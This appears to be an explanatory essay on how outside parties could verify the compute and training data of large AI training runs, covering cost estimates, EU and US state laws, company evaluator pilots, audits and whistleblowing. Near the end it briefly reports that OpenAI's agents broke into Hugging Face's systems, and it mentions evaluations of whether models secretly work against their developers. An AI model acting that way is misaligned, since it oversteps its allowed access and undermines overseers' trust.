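# Verifying compute and training data in large AI training runs as inspection gets cheaper

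## Training runs, proposed rules and the problem of checking them

Verifying AI training means having an outside party check a developer's claims about how much computation it used to make an AI model, which chips it used and what data it trained the model on. The idea comes from proposals to regulate the most powerful models by national law or by treaty, since a state may refuse to restrain its own developers if it cannot tell whether its rivals are restraining theirs. Researchers have proposed many techniques, but most have not yet been built or have not yet been tested against a determined cheat. The prices of storage and computing keep falling, which changes what inspectors can afford to record and what cheats can afford to hide.

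### What happens in a training run

The behaviour of a large language model depends on billions of numbers called weights or parameters. A training run is the computation that sets them, usually over weeks on thousands of AI chips, which are data-centre processors, such as GPUs, built for this kind of arithmetic. The training data is text, split into tokens that are each about a word or part of a word. In pre-training, the first stage, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text.

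At each step of training, the chips take a batch of text, compute the model's predictions (the forward pass) and measure the error. They then work backwards through the model to find which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, and how strongly that change would affect it (the backward pass). The resulting list of corrections is called the gradient, and the training program uses it to update the weights before the next step. Because different groups of chips process different parts of the batch, they have to combine their gradients before each update, or their copies of the model would drift apart. This exchange continues throughout the run and needs very fast cables. In the system that the company Reflection describes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each chip can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the others in its rack of 72, but only 400 gigabits (0.05 terabytes)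 a second with chips in other racks.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for a large public run. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips. At full scale, each batch held 16.8 million tokens and each chip processed 723 tokens a second, so one step took about six seconds.

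The Swiss team saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights, every 250 steps, or roughly every 24 minutes at that speed. Developers save checkpoints because hardware fails. Reflection's pre-training run for its model Beam lasted 21.9 days on 6,144 chips and recovered from interruptions 103 times, each time returning to the last checkpoint and losing the work done since. The cluster spent 1.7 of those days on other work. An inspector therefore has to expect gaps, repeats and discarded steps in the history of even an honest run.

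After pre-training, developers improve the model further, increasingly by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Beam's main RL stage used about 10,500 chips for about four weeks and produced more than 100 million attempts. For every chip that updated weights, between 3.9 and 5.4 chips were generating attempts. Generating attempts is inference, which means running a model without changing its weights. About four fifths of the chips in this stage were therefore doing the same sort of work as chips that serve customers.

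*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes further cases that blur the boundary of a training run, such as training on text written by other AI models and updating a model so often that nobody can easily say when a new one begins. It recommends counting by default all computation that contributes directly to changes in a deployed model's weights, with specific exclusions.

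### Estimating the computation

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Two formulas are in common use, one starting from the model and the other from the hardware. The first is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total computation in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter and token in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and about twice as many in the backward pass. For the Swiss model this gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

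Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the figure at 6.74 × 10²⁴. Most of the gap probably comes from attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the same text. The compute it needs grows with the length of the text as well as the size of the model. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives a fuller formula, which adds 12 × layers × attention heads × size of a head × length of text for each token. For the Swiss model, this adds about 8 per cent, bringing the total to 6.8 × 10²⁴.

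The short formula holds for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so N is the number of active parameters, as in the estimates in *ÜberWeb* (2026). Beam, for example, has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and it trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while wrongly using the total would give 7.2 × 10²⁵, well above the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's AI Act presumes a model to have "high-impact capabilities".

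The hardware formula is

C ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation, or MFU, is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the arithmetic the model strictly needs. The rest is lost to waiting for data, communication and other overheads. According to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.1's developers reported 38 to 43 per cent. For Beam, 6,144 chips running for 21.9 days at a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second could have done 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But utilisation averaged 18 per cent while the run was going, and only 77 per cent of the time went into steps that were kept in the final model. Multiplying by both percentages gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within a tenth of the figure from the first formula.

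The agreement is reassuring because the two calculations start from different facts, but it depends on two percentages that the developer supplied. Someone who knew only the number of chips and the dates could say that Beam's pre-training used less than 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but not whether it used more than 10²⁵. Even this ceiling assumes 16-bit arithmetic, and chips run faster in coarser number formats. There is also no normal utilisation that an outsider could safely assume. Beam's utilisation was 21 per cent when pre-training was going smoothly and 7.7 per cent in a later stage on very long texts, with no sign of anything improper in either.

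Reinforcement learning (RL) needs its own compute count. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate each token, another for a reference copy of the model to read it, and the usual six operations per parameter for the update, which comes to about ten operations per parameter for each generated token. RL can also take more chip time than everything before it. Beam's RL took about 290,000 chip-days, against 135,000 for pre-training, so a limit that covered only pre-training would have left out more than half of the chip time in those two stages.

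### What the rules might be

The simplest proposal is a limit on total computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes FLOP thresholds to cap the scale of training. The *Summary* published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, sets out how states would monitor training above one threshold and prohibit it above another. The proposal also restricts research, because better algorithms and hardware make capable models easier to train over time. A compute limit is attractive because it concerns a single number, which developers can estimate before they start. Its weakness is that this number is only a proxy for what the model can do, which is what people worry about.

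Other rules address the worry more directly but need more information. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and detailed design for monitoring, lists several properties of a training run that a rule could cover. These include the training data (for instance, whether it contains code for breaking into computers), the training method (such as the share of steps that use reinforcement learning), and the finished model's score on agreed tests. Rules can also combine these properties. For example, a model that has had more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on writing code might not be allowed to exceed a certain score.

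Other rules apply between training and release. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the example of compulsory tests of whether a model would make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, with large-scale deployment on hold until the developer has dealt with any unmanageable risk. They argue that the proposed rules are more alike than they look, because the hard part of checking each one is establishing which models, data and code the developer really used. Once that is established, one can run whatever test the rule requires. I think this is right for most of the proposed rules, though it matters how exact the rule is. Baker and colleagues note that their methods aim to check a rule about 90 per cent of a model's training data. A rule about all of the data may be beyond those methods, because a developer could break it with very little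 computing.

### Why looking at the data centre is not enough

Training a model for medicine takes the same chips as training one for crime. Shavit observes that the two differ at most in code and data, which can't be seen from outside. He compares the problem to uranium enrichment, where the same types of centrifuge can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, depending on how their owner arranges them and how long they run. An AI cluster is even more flexible, because a change of software can switch it from one use to the other.

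*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that verifying a treaty on AI requires the inspected state's cooperation. Satellites and spies can show the broad outline of a state's investment in computing and electric power, but they give no reliable detail on what the machines compute. The inspected state has good reasons to be wary of cooperating, because the weights, code and data that would settle the question are among its developers' most valuable secrets.

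Most proposals start from the chips because they are physical objects, which makes them easier to control than data or algorithms, which take up very little space. Electricity use also leaves a physical trace, but electricity has many other uses. Focusing on chips misses small training runs and the copying of a finished model, which can go unnoticed once someone has the weights.

### Prover, verifier and covert adversary

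The terms "prover" and "verifier" in this literature come from computer security. The prover runs the chips and claims to follow a rule, and the verifier checks the claim. In domestic regulation, the prover would typically be a company and the verifier a public authority. Under a treaty, the prover could be a state that answers for the companies on its territory, and the verifier could be another state or an international body. When states inspect each other, each is both prover and verifier.

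Shavit assumes that the prover is a covert adversary, a party that may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. A company that fears prosecution fits this description, as does a government that wants its rival to keep observing a treaty. Verification is of little use against a government that openly abandons the treaty. A covert adversary cannot keep looking compliant by refusing an inspection, because, as Baker and colleagues note, the verifier can treat refusal as a sign of a violation.

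The assumption makes the task easier because the verifier only has to make detection likely enough to deter the prover from cheating. The prover may still be powerful, however. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats a well-resourced state as the main threat, and Shavit wants his system to withstand government hackers who may tamper with hardware, software and the supply of chips.

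### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker and colleagues divide the problem according to what the prover has declared, that is, reported to the verifier in confidence. Owners and users of large clusters would declare which chips they have and what they do with them. The verifier then has to establish four things:

- **Declared uses are true (1.A).** The prover really did the training or other work it reported. A false declaration might describe a small, harmless model when the chips in fact trained a larger one.
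- **Declared uses are compliant (1.B).** A truthful declaration can still describe a violation, such as prohibited biological data in the training set or a release without the required tests.
- **Known clusters have no undeclared uses (2.A).** A prover might report chips as idle, or as busy with something else, while they work on a secret run.
- **No large clusters are undeclared (2.B).** The hidden chips could stand in a building nobody has reported, in an unreported part of a known data centre, or in small groups across many places.

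If all four hold, no large violation has occurred, because every large use of computing is either declared or undeclared and the list covers both. Erben and colleagues also begin by distinguishing between verifying declared amounts of training compute and verifying that no runs are missing from the declarations.

A "large" training run here is one that uses as much computation as thousands of high-end chips could do over several months. Baker and colleagues keep the definition loose on purpose, since a figure based on today's chips would soon be out of date. Two thousand chips running for two months provide 120,000 chip-days, so Beam's pre-training, which used 135,000, only just qualifies.

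The division also shows where a regime is likely to fail. A sensible cheat will target the claim that the verifier checks worst, so excellent scrutiny of declared runs is worth little if hiding a cluster is easy. Baker and colleagues acknowledge one way around the scheme. A prover could do part of a forbidden run on unreported time in a known data centre and the rest on hidden chips, keeping each part below the size that counts as large. They propose setting the threshold for each check at about half that for the agreement as a whole, which requires the verifier to notice smaller discrepancies.

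## What cheaper storage and computing make affordable

To check a declared training run, a verifier needs records of it, which are stored on hard drives, and may want to repeat part of it on trusted AI chips. Both hard drives and AI chips became far cheaper over several decades, so a developer can now save a copy of a model every hour during training for a small fraction of the training cost. But storage prices have been rising since 2025, and cheaper computing helps the verifier less than one might expect.

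### The price of a terabyte

The backup company Backblaze paid more than $110 per terabyte (TB) for hard drives in 2009 and just under $30 in 2017, a fall of about 15 per cent a year, according to its *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*. It later paid about $14. In *Storage prices have sort of stopped dropping*, Cai plotted prices from 2000 onwards and found that the decline had slowed markedly, even setting aside a jump in early 2012 after floods in Thailand.

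Since then the decline has reversed. *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad* (Kretzschmar, 2026) reports prices from eight years of the author's own receipts for external drives. He paid $18.00 per TB in November 2018 and $11.11 in October 2023, a fall of about 9 per cent a year. By May 2025 he was paying $14.00, and in November 2026 the same 20 TB model was on sale at $27.50 per TB. Prices for refurbished data-centre drives had also risen, with one model going from $11.80 to $29.45 per TB in about two years.

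One hobbyist's receipts are thin evidence, but wholesale prices also rose, if less sharply. According to Tom's Hardware's *HDD prices spike as AI infrastructure and China's PC push collide*, contract prices for hard drives rose about 4 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, the sharpest rise in eight quarters. GMT8 Press (2026) reported a further rise of 10 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *WDC Slides Overnight Post-Earnings Despite Goldman’s Upside Call*, the manufacturer Western Digital earned 28 per cent more per terabyte in its latest quarter than a year before. Wholesale prices lag behind shop prices because the largest customers buy under long contracts, and manufacturers can raise prices only when those contracts are renewed.

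Shanklin (2026), in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, attributes the rise to the storage needs of AI data centres. Supply is not catching up quickly. 鲍 (2026), in *希捷电话会*, reports on an earnings call in which managers at Seagate, another large manufacturer, said they had already allocated most of their data-centre capacity up to 2028. They plan to fit more data on each drive instead of making more drives. Seagate's cost of producing a terabyte is still falling, but by a mid-single-digit percentage a year, compared with 15 per cent in the past. Because the technology is still improving, prices could fall again once supply meets demand, but Western Digital's finance chief expects them to keep rising for at least another three or four quarters.

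Memory chip prices have risen even faster. Tom's Hardware's *Seagate CCO says storage price hikes are ‘the new normal’* cites a forecast that contract prices for server memory would rise by about 90 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Gear Live (2026) cites a forecast of a further 13 to 18 per cent rise in the third quarter. These increases raise a verifier's costs for processing records more than for storing them, because every server and AI chip needs memory.

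### The price of computation

The usual measure of computing hardware is the price of a gigaflop, the capacity to do a billion operations a second. Human Progress' *Vastly cheaper computation* puts it at $18.7 million in 1984 and $640 in 2000, so it halved about every 13 months. The chips that trained Beam have a peak speed of 2.25 million gigaflops each. If such a chip costs $40,000 (an assumed round figure), a gigaflop now costs about two cents, and the price has halved roughly every 21 months since 2000. Even this slower rate overstates the fall in price, because the modern figure counts low-precision 16-bit arithmetic and leaves out the cost of the rest of the machine.

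The relevant price for a training run is the price per operation that the chips actually complete. Suppose a developer pays $3 an hour for each chip, again an assumed figure. Beam's pre-training took 135,000 chip-days, so the computing would have cost about $9.7 million, or a little under $3 for every 10¹⁸ FLOP. That rate gives a rough price for larger runs, which can be compared with the cost of checking them.

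### A storage budget for one run

Training a dense model with 1 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, by the formula 6 × N × D. At Beam's rate, a 90-day run would cost about $500 million and use about 81,000 chips. A mixture-of-experts model of the same size, trained on the same data for the same time but using a tenth of its parameters for each token, would need a tenth of the computation, at a cost of about $50 million and with about 8,100 chips. The developer's real spending would be well above these amounts, which exclude reinforcement learning, failed experiments and salaries and cover only pre-training.

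A reasonable estimate of the storage price for a large buyer in late 2026 is $20 per TB. Seagate took in $4.23 billion in revenue in the quarter to 2 October 2026 and shipped 220 exabytes (220 million TB), which is about $19 per TB.

At two bytes per parameter, one snapshot of the weights takes 2 TB. Hourly snapshots over 90 days add up to 2,160 snapshots, or 4.3 petabytes (PB, a thousand TB). The drives to hold them cost about $86,000. About a hundred of the 44 TB drives that Seagate now ships would be enough. At four bytes per token, the whole training corpus takes only 120 TB and costs $2,400 to store.

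Weights alone show what the model looked like at a given hour, but they are not enough to resume training from that point. The optimiser, the part of the training program that turns gradients into weight changes, usually keeps running averages of past gradients for every parameter, and often a more precise copy of the weights. In a common arrangement, these add 12 bytes per parameter to the original two, so a full checkpoint of the example model takes 14 TB. A verifier who wants to re-run a stretch of training needs full checkpoints, at least at the points where a re-run might start.

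| Record kept for 90 days | Size | Drives at $20 per TB | Share of a $50 million run | Share of a $500 million run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 120 TB | $2,400 | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
| Weights, every hour | 4.3 PB | $86,000 | 0.17% | 0.017% |
| Full checkpoint, every hour | 30 PB | $605,000 | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| Full checkpoint, every 24 minutes | 76 PB | $1.5 million | 3% | 0.3% |

The 24-minute interval in the last row is how often the Swiss team saved checkpoints of its model Apertus. Developers don't need to keep every checkpoint as training continues, so the sums are close to the extra cost of keeping them all.

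Besides drives, storage requires servers, electricity and spare copies in case a drive fails. If these raised the total to five times the price of the drives, hourly snapshots of the weights would cost about $430,000, still less than 1 per cent of the cost of the cheaper run. Guarding the drives may well cost more than buying them, because each snapshot is a complete copy of the model.

The rise in prices since 2023 has added $71,000 to the cost of the drives for the hourly snapshots, from $48,000 at Kretzschmar's lowest price to $119,000 at his latest. That increase would not decide whether a developer or a treaty body can afford to keep such records. The quantity is not a problem in a tight market either, since 4.3 PB is about 0.002 per cent of what Seagate ships in a quarter.

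The verifier can also limit how long records must be kept. Shavit designed his inspections to detect forbidden runs from the past few months, so the owner of the chips could reuse drives by overwriting older snapshots. Another option is to save snapshots less often. One a day for the same 90 days would take 180 TB and cost $3,600.

As runs grow, storage tends to take a smaller share of their cost, because the size of a checkpoint depends on the number of parameters, while the computation depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. If a developer triples both, each checkpoint becomes three times as large and the computation nine times as large. At constant prices, storing the same number of checkpoints then takes a third of its former share of the budget. Storage takes a larger share for mixture-of-experts models, because the developer stores all the parameters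 but uses only some of them for each token. The table's two right-hand columns differ tenfold for that reason alone. Storage's share also rises if computing gets cheaper while hard drives get more expensive, as may have happened in 2026.

### Why full network traffic is out of reach

A verifier might prefer to record everything the chips send to one another, since that would leave the prover less room to choose what goes on record. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) roughly estimate how much data that is in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a project supervised by a MIRI researcher. They start from DeepSeek-R1, whose 671 billion parameters produce 1.34 TB of gradients at two bytes each. A node (a group of closely connected chips, such as a rack of 72) both sends and receives that amount at every step. At one step every ten seconds, the traffic is about 2.6 × 10¹¹ bytes a second,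 which they round down to 10¹¹.

At 10¹¹ bytes a second, a single node's traffic comes to about 780 PB over 90 days. The drives to store it would cost $15.6 million, about 33 times the roughly $470,000 it would cost to rent the node's 72 chips for the same period at $3 per chip-hour. The dense example model needs some 1,100 such nodes, and their combined traffic of roughly 870 exabytes would fill all the drives Seagate ships in a year at its current rate.

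Sarbakysh and Moskvin stress that the estimate is loose, but for the dense model it would have to be about 200,000 times too high for the full traffic to be as cheap to store as the hourly snapshots. The estimate may well be too low, because it leaves out the traffic between chips in the same rack. The links in Beam's racks allow 1.8 TB a second per chip, so 72 chips exchanging data continuously at that rate for 90 days would produce about 1,000 exabytes. A recorder could discard repeated copies of the same numbers, but the savings would need to be enormous to change the conclusion.

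Inference produces far less traffic between nodes than training, because the nodes do not combine gradients. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume that each chip produces at most about 10,000 tokens a second. At two bytes per token, a node of 72 chips then sends 1.4 million bytes a second. Rounded to 10⁶ bytes a second, that is about 8 TB per node over 90 days, which fits on one hard drive and costs $160 to store.

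Inference produces so little data that storing every attempt generated during reinforcement learning (RL) could be inexpensive. If the roughly 8,400 chips that generated attempts in Beam's main RL stage had produced text at the rate just given, four weeks of output would have come to about 280 TB, and the drives to store it would have cost less than $6,000. The chips also have to receive new weights during training, and those transfers are much larger, but a verifier who has the checkpoints does not need a second copy of the weights from the network.

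Storing hashes of training traffic is an affordable substitute for storing the traffic itself. A standard cryptographic hash turns a piece of data of any length into 32 bytes. If a device on the cable cut the traffic into one-megabyte pieces and kept only the hash of each, the 780 PB from one node would shrink to 25 TB, which would cost $500 to store. Across all the nodes of the example run, the drives would cost about 0.1 per cent as much as the computation. Nobody can recover the data from its hash, so a verifier can use the hash only to confirm that data produced later, for instance by repeating the same training step, matches what passed through the cable.

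Storing short samples of the raw traffic is also affordable. Ten minutes from one node comes to 60 TB. But each hard drive writes only a few hundred megabytes a second, so keeping up with a single node would take several hundred drives working at once. The recorder would need faster and more expensive storage.

### Repeating part of the run

Re-execution has a different cost structure from storage. Suppose the verifier repeats a share s of a run that took C FLOP, at a price of p dollars per FLOP. The trusted chips will probably cost more to use than the developer's own, so let k stand for that extra expense, with k = 1 meaning none. Then

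cost of the check ÷ cost of the run = (s × C × p × k) ÷ (C × p) = s × k

Repeating 1 per cent of a training run costs 1 per cent as much as the run (times k), whatever the price of computing. For the dense example model, that is $5 million. If the price per FLOP halves over the next few years and the leading developer uses ten times as much computation, the new run will cost $2.5 billion and the check will cost $25 million, five times as much as before.

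In practice k may be well above one. Baker and colleagues expect that this kind of checking will need separate, physically secured clusters that both sides trust. Repeating 1 per cent of the dense run would keep about 810 chips busy for 90 days. Their owner cannot freely rent them out between inspections, as a cloud company would, so the idle time adds to the cost of each check. A trusted cluster also has to grow with the largest runs, or the checks will take longer and longer.

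One way to reduce the share of a run that the verifier repeats is to check shorter stretches. If a prover has falsified a given share of a run, the chance of catching it with random checks depends mainly on how many stretches the verifier picks, and much less on how long each one is. Fifty one-hour stretches make up 2.3 per cent of a 90-day run and cost $11.6 million to repeat for the dense model. Fifty 24-minute stretches make up 0.9 per cent and cost $4.6 million. The shorter stretches require more frequent checkpoints, which add about $900,000 to the storage bill. Cheap storage helps the verifier most here, because each dollar spent on extra drives saves about eight dollars of repeated computation.

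The other way to save money is to wait. If the price of computing keeps halving every 21 months, a check done a year after the run costs about a third less than one done immediately. But by then the developer may have been selling the model for months, and anyone who has obtained the weights can keep using them whatever the result. Requiring checks to be complete before deployment would rule out this saving.

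Whether a constant share is a problem depends on who pays. A developer that can afford $2.5 billion for a run can presumably afford another $25 million, and a rule could require it to pay for its own inspection. A public authority with a fixed budget is worse off, because its costs depend on the size of the largest runs, not the price of chips.

The outlook is better for a rule with a fixed threshold. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's figure, costs about $30 million at Beam's rate, and repeating 1 per cent of it costs about $300,000. Both costs halve each time the price per FLOP halves, so checking a run gets cheaper, but more developers can afford to cross the threshold and the authority has more runs to check. If the number of runs above the threshold doubles whenever the price halves, the total cost of checking them stays the same. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed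 for a given capability, so the authority may have to lower the threshold as well and check still more runs.

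## The case for reports, audits and whistleblowers

Reflection's own software recorded how long Beam's pre-training ran, how heavily the chips were used and what share of the time was lost. Any developer with thousands of chips keeps such records, since it has to pay for the machines, share them among teams and restart failed jobs. The simplest way to verify a training run is therefore to make the developer report these figures, have an outsider check them against the records, and protect employees who reveal that the reported figures are false.

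Regulators of other industries already work this way. Tax authorities start from people's own returns and compare them with what employers and banks report. Anthropic has compared its outside evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory outside testing of AI models and cites aviation regulation as his example, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

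Records are also more exact than outside observation. For Beam's pre-training, the number of chips and the dates gave only an upper bound on compute, about seven times the real figure. Auditors need no new devices to read a developer's records, so audits could start now.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires more information about compute and data than any of the American laws described below. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. A model that passes this threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and its developer must assess and reduce serious risks, though it can argue that the model is an exception. Most providers of general-purpose models must also document the computation used in training, the training time, the energy consumed and the origin of the data, and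 the Commission's AI Office can ask to see this documentation.

The public gets much less detail. Each provider has to publish a summary of its training data, using a template that covers the main datasets, the internet domains that supplied the most text, and data sizes in broad ranges. A publisher can check whether its website is listed but can't tell from the summary whether the list is complete.

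The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 it can demand the documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model, with help from independent experts and access that may include the source code. A developer that supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could ask for logs and invoices and use them to recalculate the reported compute. But neither article mentions data centre visits, and a developer that falsely puts its model's compute just below the threshold sends no notification that might prompt questions.

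American state laws deal more with safety procedures than with quantities. Illinois's SB 315, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 are very similar in scope and substance, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The developers they cover must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, issue transparency reports on their models, and send state officials risk assessments and reports of serious safety incidents. The Illinois and New York laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists items that an Illinois transparency report must contain, such as the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on it. The list includes no compute figure or description of the training data.

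Even so, compute helps determine who has to comply. California's law, on which Illinois largely based its own, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and developers count the operations themselves.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a large developer must hire an outside party every year to audit its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A developer is large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026). The developer must keep each unredacted audit report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, and send copies to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

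Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move from documenting safety procedures to demonstrating that they work. That is a real change, but the audits don't verify training runs. An auditor might look at compute records, but the duty as the law firms describe it does not include recalculating the size of a run. A developer that undercounts its compute and so stays below the threshold never has to hire an auditor. New York doesn't require independent audits.

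### What companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from all of them. The accord creates no legal duty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method. The controls concern what models can do and whether they behave as intended, so a company could comply fully without showing anyone how much computation it used.

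Anthropic went further in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that the company had begun to give "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic considers its compute and training information too commercially sensitive to publish, but says it will give evaluators deep access to its information and let them report their conclusions. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can insist on narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question.

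According to the same report, model architecture remains off limits. If that includes the number of parameters, METR cannot use the formula 6 × N × D and would have to estimate compute from chips, time and utilisation alone. In any case, METR's stated task is to assess risks and safety practices, and it does not include checking a compute total.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access in September, but the pilot OpenAI announced on 16 November is narrower. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors checkpoints, source code and training data "based on what each evaluation needs". Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during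 training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. An assessor with checkpoints and training data would have much of what it needs to verify a training run, but none of the four has that job.

OpenAI also controls much of what the assessors can learn from its staff. It will choose which employees Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, under a condition quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can at least say so. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report copied by Head Topics,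 a researcher complains that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. An unguarded remark about an unreported run would most likely appear in those messages.

Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic is paying directly for evaluations by the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Several evaluators have argued in an open letter that evaluators working inside a developer should have no other significant business with it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding such work and no standard for what evaluators may see.

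### What an auditor can confirm

Suppose a developer had rented Beam's 6,144 chips from a cloud company for 21.9 days. The bill would show about 3.2 million chip-hours on a particular type of chip. If the developer owns its chips, an auditor can instead compare purchase and delivery records with the machines in the building. Either way, the auditor learns the number of chips, the time and the peak speed, which is enough to set an upper limit on the computation. These records are the most trustworthy part of the evidence because they come from another company, and the developer would need an accomplice there to falsify them.

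Utilisation, the remaining part of the formula, comes from the developer's own monitoring. With Reflection's figures for utilisation and lost time, the bill corresponds to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the same chips had run at 43 per cent, the top of the range reported for Llama 3.1, and lost no time to failures, they would have done 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The bill would be the same, but the total would be above the European threshold instead of well below it. An auditor can also calculate the compute from the number of parameters and tokens, as long as the developer has reported those honestly.

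Scheduler logs help auditors find work that the developer has not declared. The scheduler assigns jobs to chips, and its log records which chips each job used, when the job started and ended, and who submitted it. The auditor adds up the jobs' chip time and compares the total with the bill. If Reflection had declared Beam's pre-training but not its reinforcement learning, about two thirds of the chip time in those two stages would have had no declared use.

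A dishonest developer would fill the gap with a false description. It could plausibly claim that the chips were serving customers, since about four fifths of the chips in Beam's main reinforcement learning stage were running the model without changing it, as they would when serving customers. The auditor could then ask for the customers' requests and payments. Each false record needs others to support it, which gives the auditor more chances to find a contradiction. But the developer's administrators can edit its scheduler log, request log and utilisation figures. Payments are harder to invent because they pass through banks.

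Baker and colleagues list financial audits and suppliers' records among the supplements to their main methods, because a determined state could get around such audits and records. They also suggest simple plausibility checks. For instance, an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations deserves a closer look.

Claims about data are harder to audit from documents. Contracts show what a developer licensed and download logs show what it copied from the internet, but neither shows what it trained the model on. The settings for a run name its data files, but an auditor still has to trust that the chips processed those files and no others. The auditor needs technical tests to link the data to the finished weights.

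Auditors also need time to review all this. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated. They had six days on site, Mother Jones reports, and handed much of the analysis to AI agents that they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

### Evidence from people

Forged records are least likely to be exposed when everyone who knows about them stays silent. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence, which all rely on how hard it is to keep a large group from talking.

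In a whistleblower programme, the verifier would confidentially show employees some of their employer's declarations. An engineer who spent March on a secret training run might read that the cluster had been serving customers that month, and could privately report that this was false. Baker and colleagues propose that verifiers regularly meet staff in person, so that the employer could not easily cut off contact. Anonymity and financial rewards would encourage people to come forward. Reports would be limited to agreed questions about compliance, to protect the employer's other secrets.

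Interviews can expose a false declaration even if nobody wants to reveal it. A verifier might ask several engineers separately what ran on a cluster, for how long and why it stopped. Instead of answering from memory, engineers who are lying have to agree on a story in advance and keep to it under questions they did not foresee. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

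Intelligence agencies can work without the prover's cooperation. They might find plans that contradict the declaration by recruiting an employee, intercepting messages or breaking into a computer. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. States with weak agencies could rely on stronger ones. A third country might trust the United States and China to catch each other's violations, since each has an interest in doing so. But an agency may be unwilling to reveal how it knows something, which makes its evidence hard for others to check.

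Reports, audits and whistleblowing can be used soonest because they need no new chips, sensors or protocols, and regulators and treaty bodies have used all of them before. Illinois already requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates to the employees who report and quarterly summaries for directors. Covered employees can also call a state hotline. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

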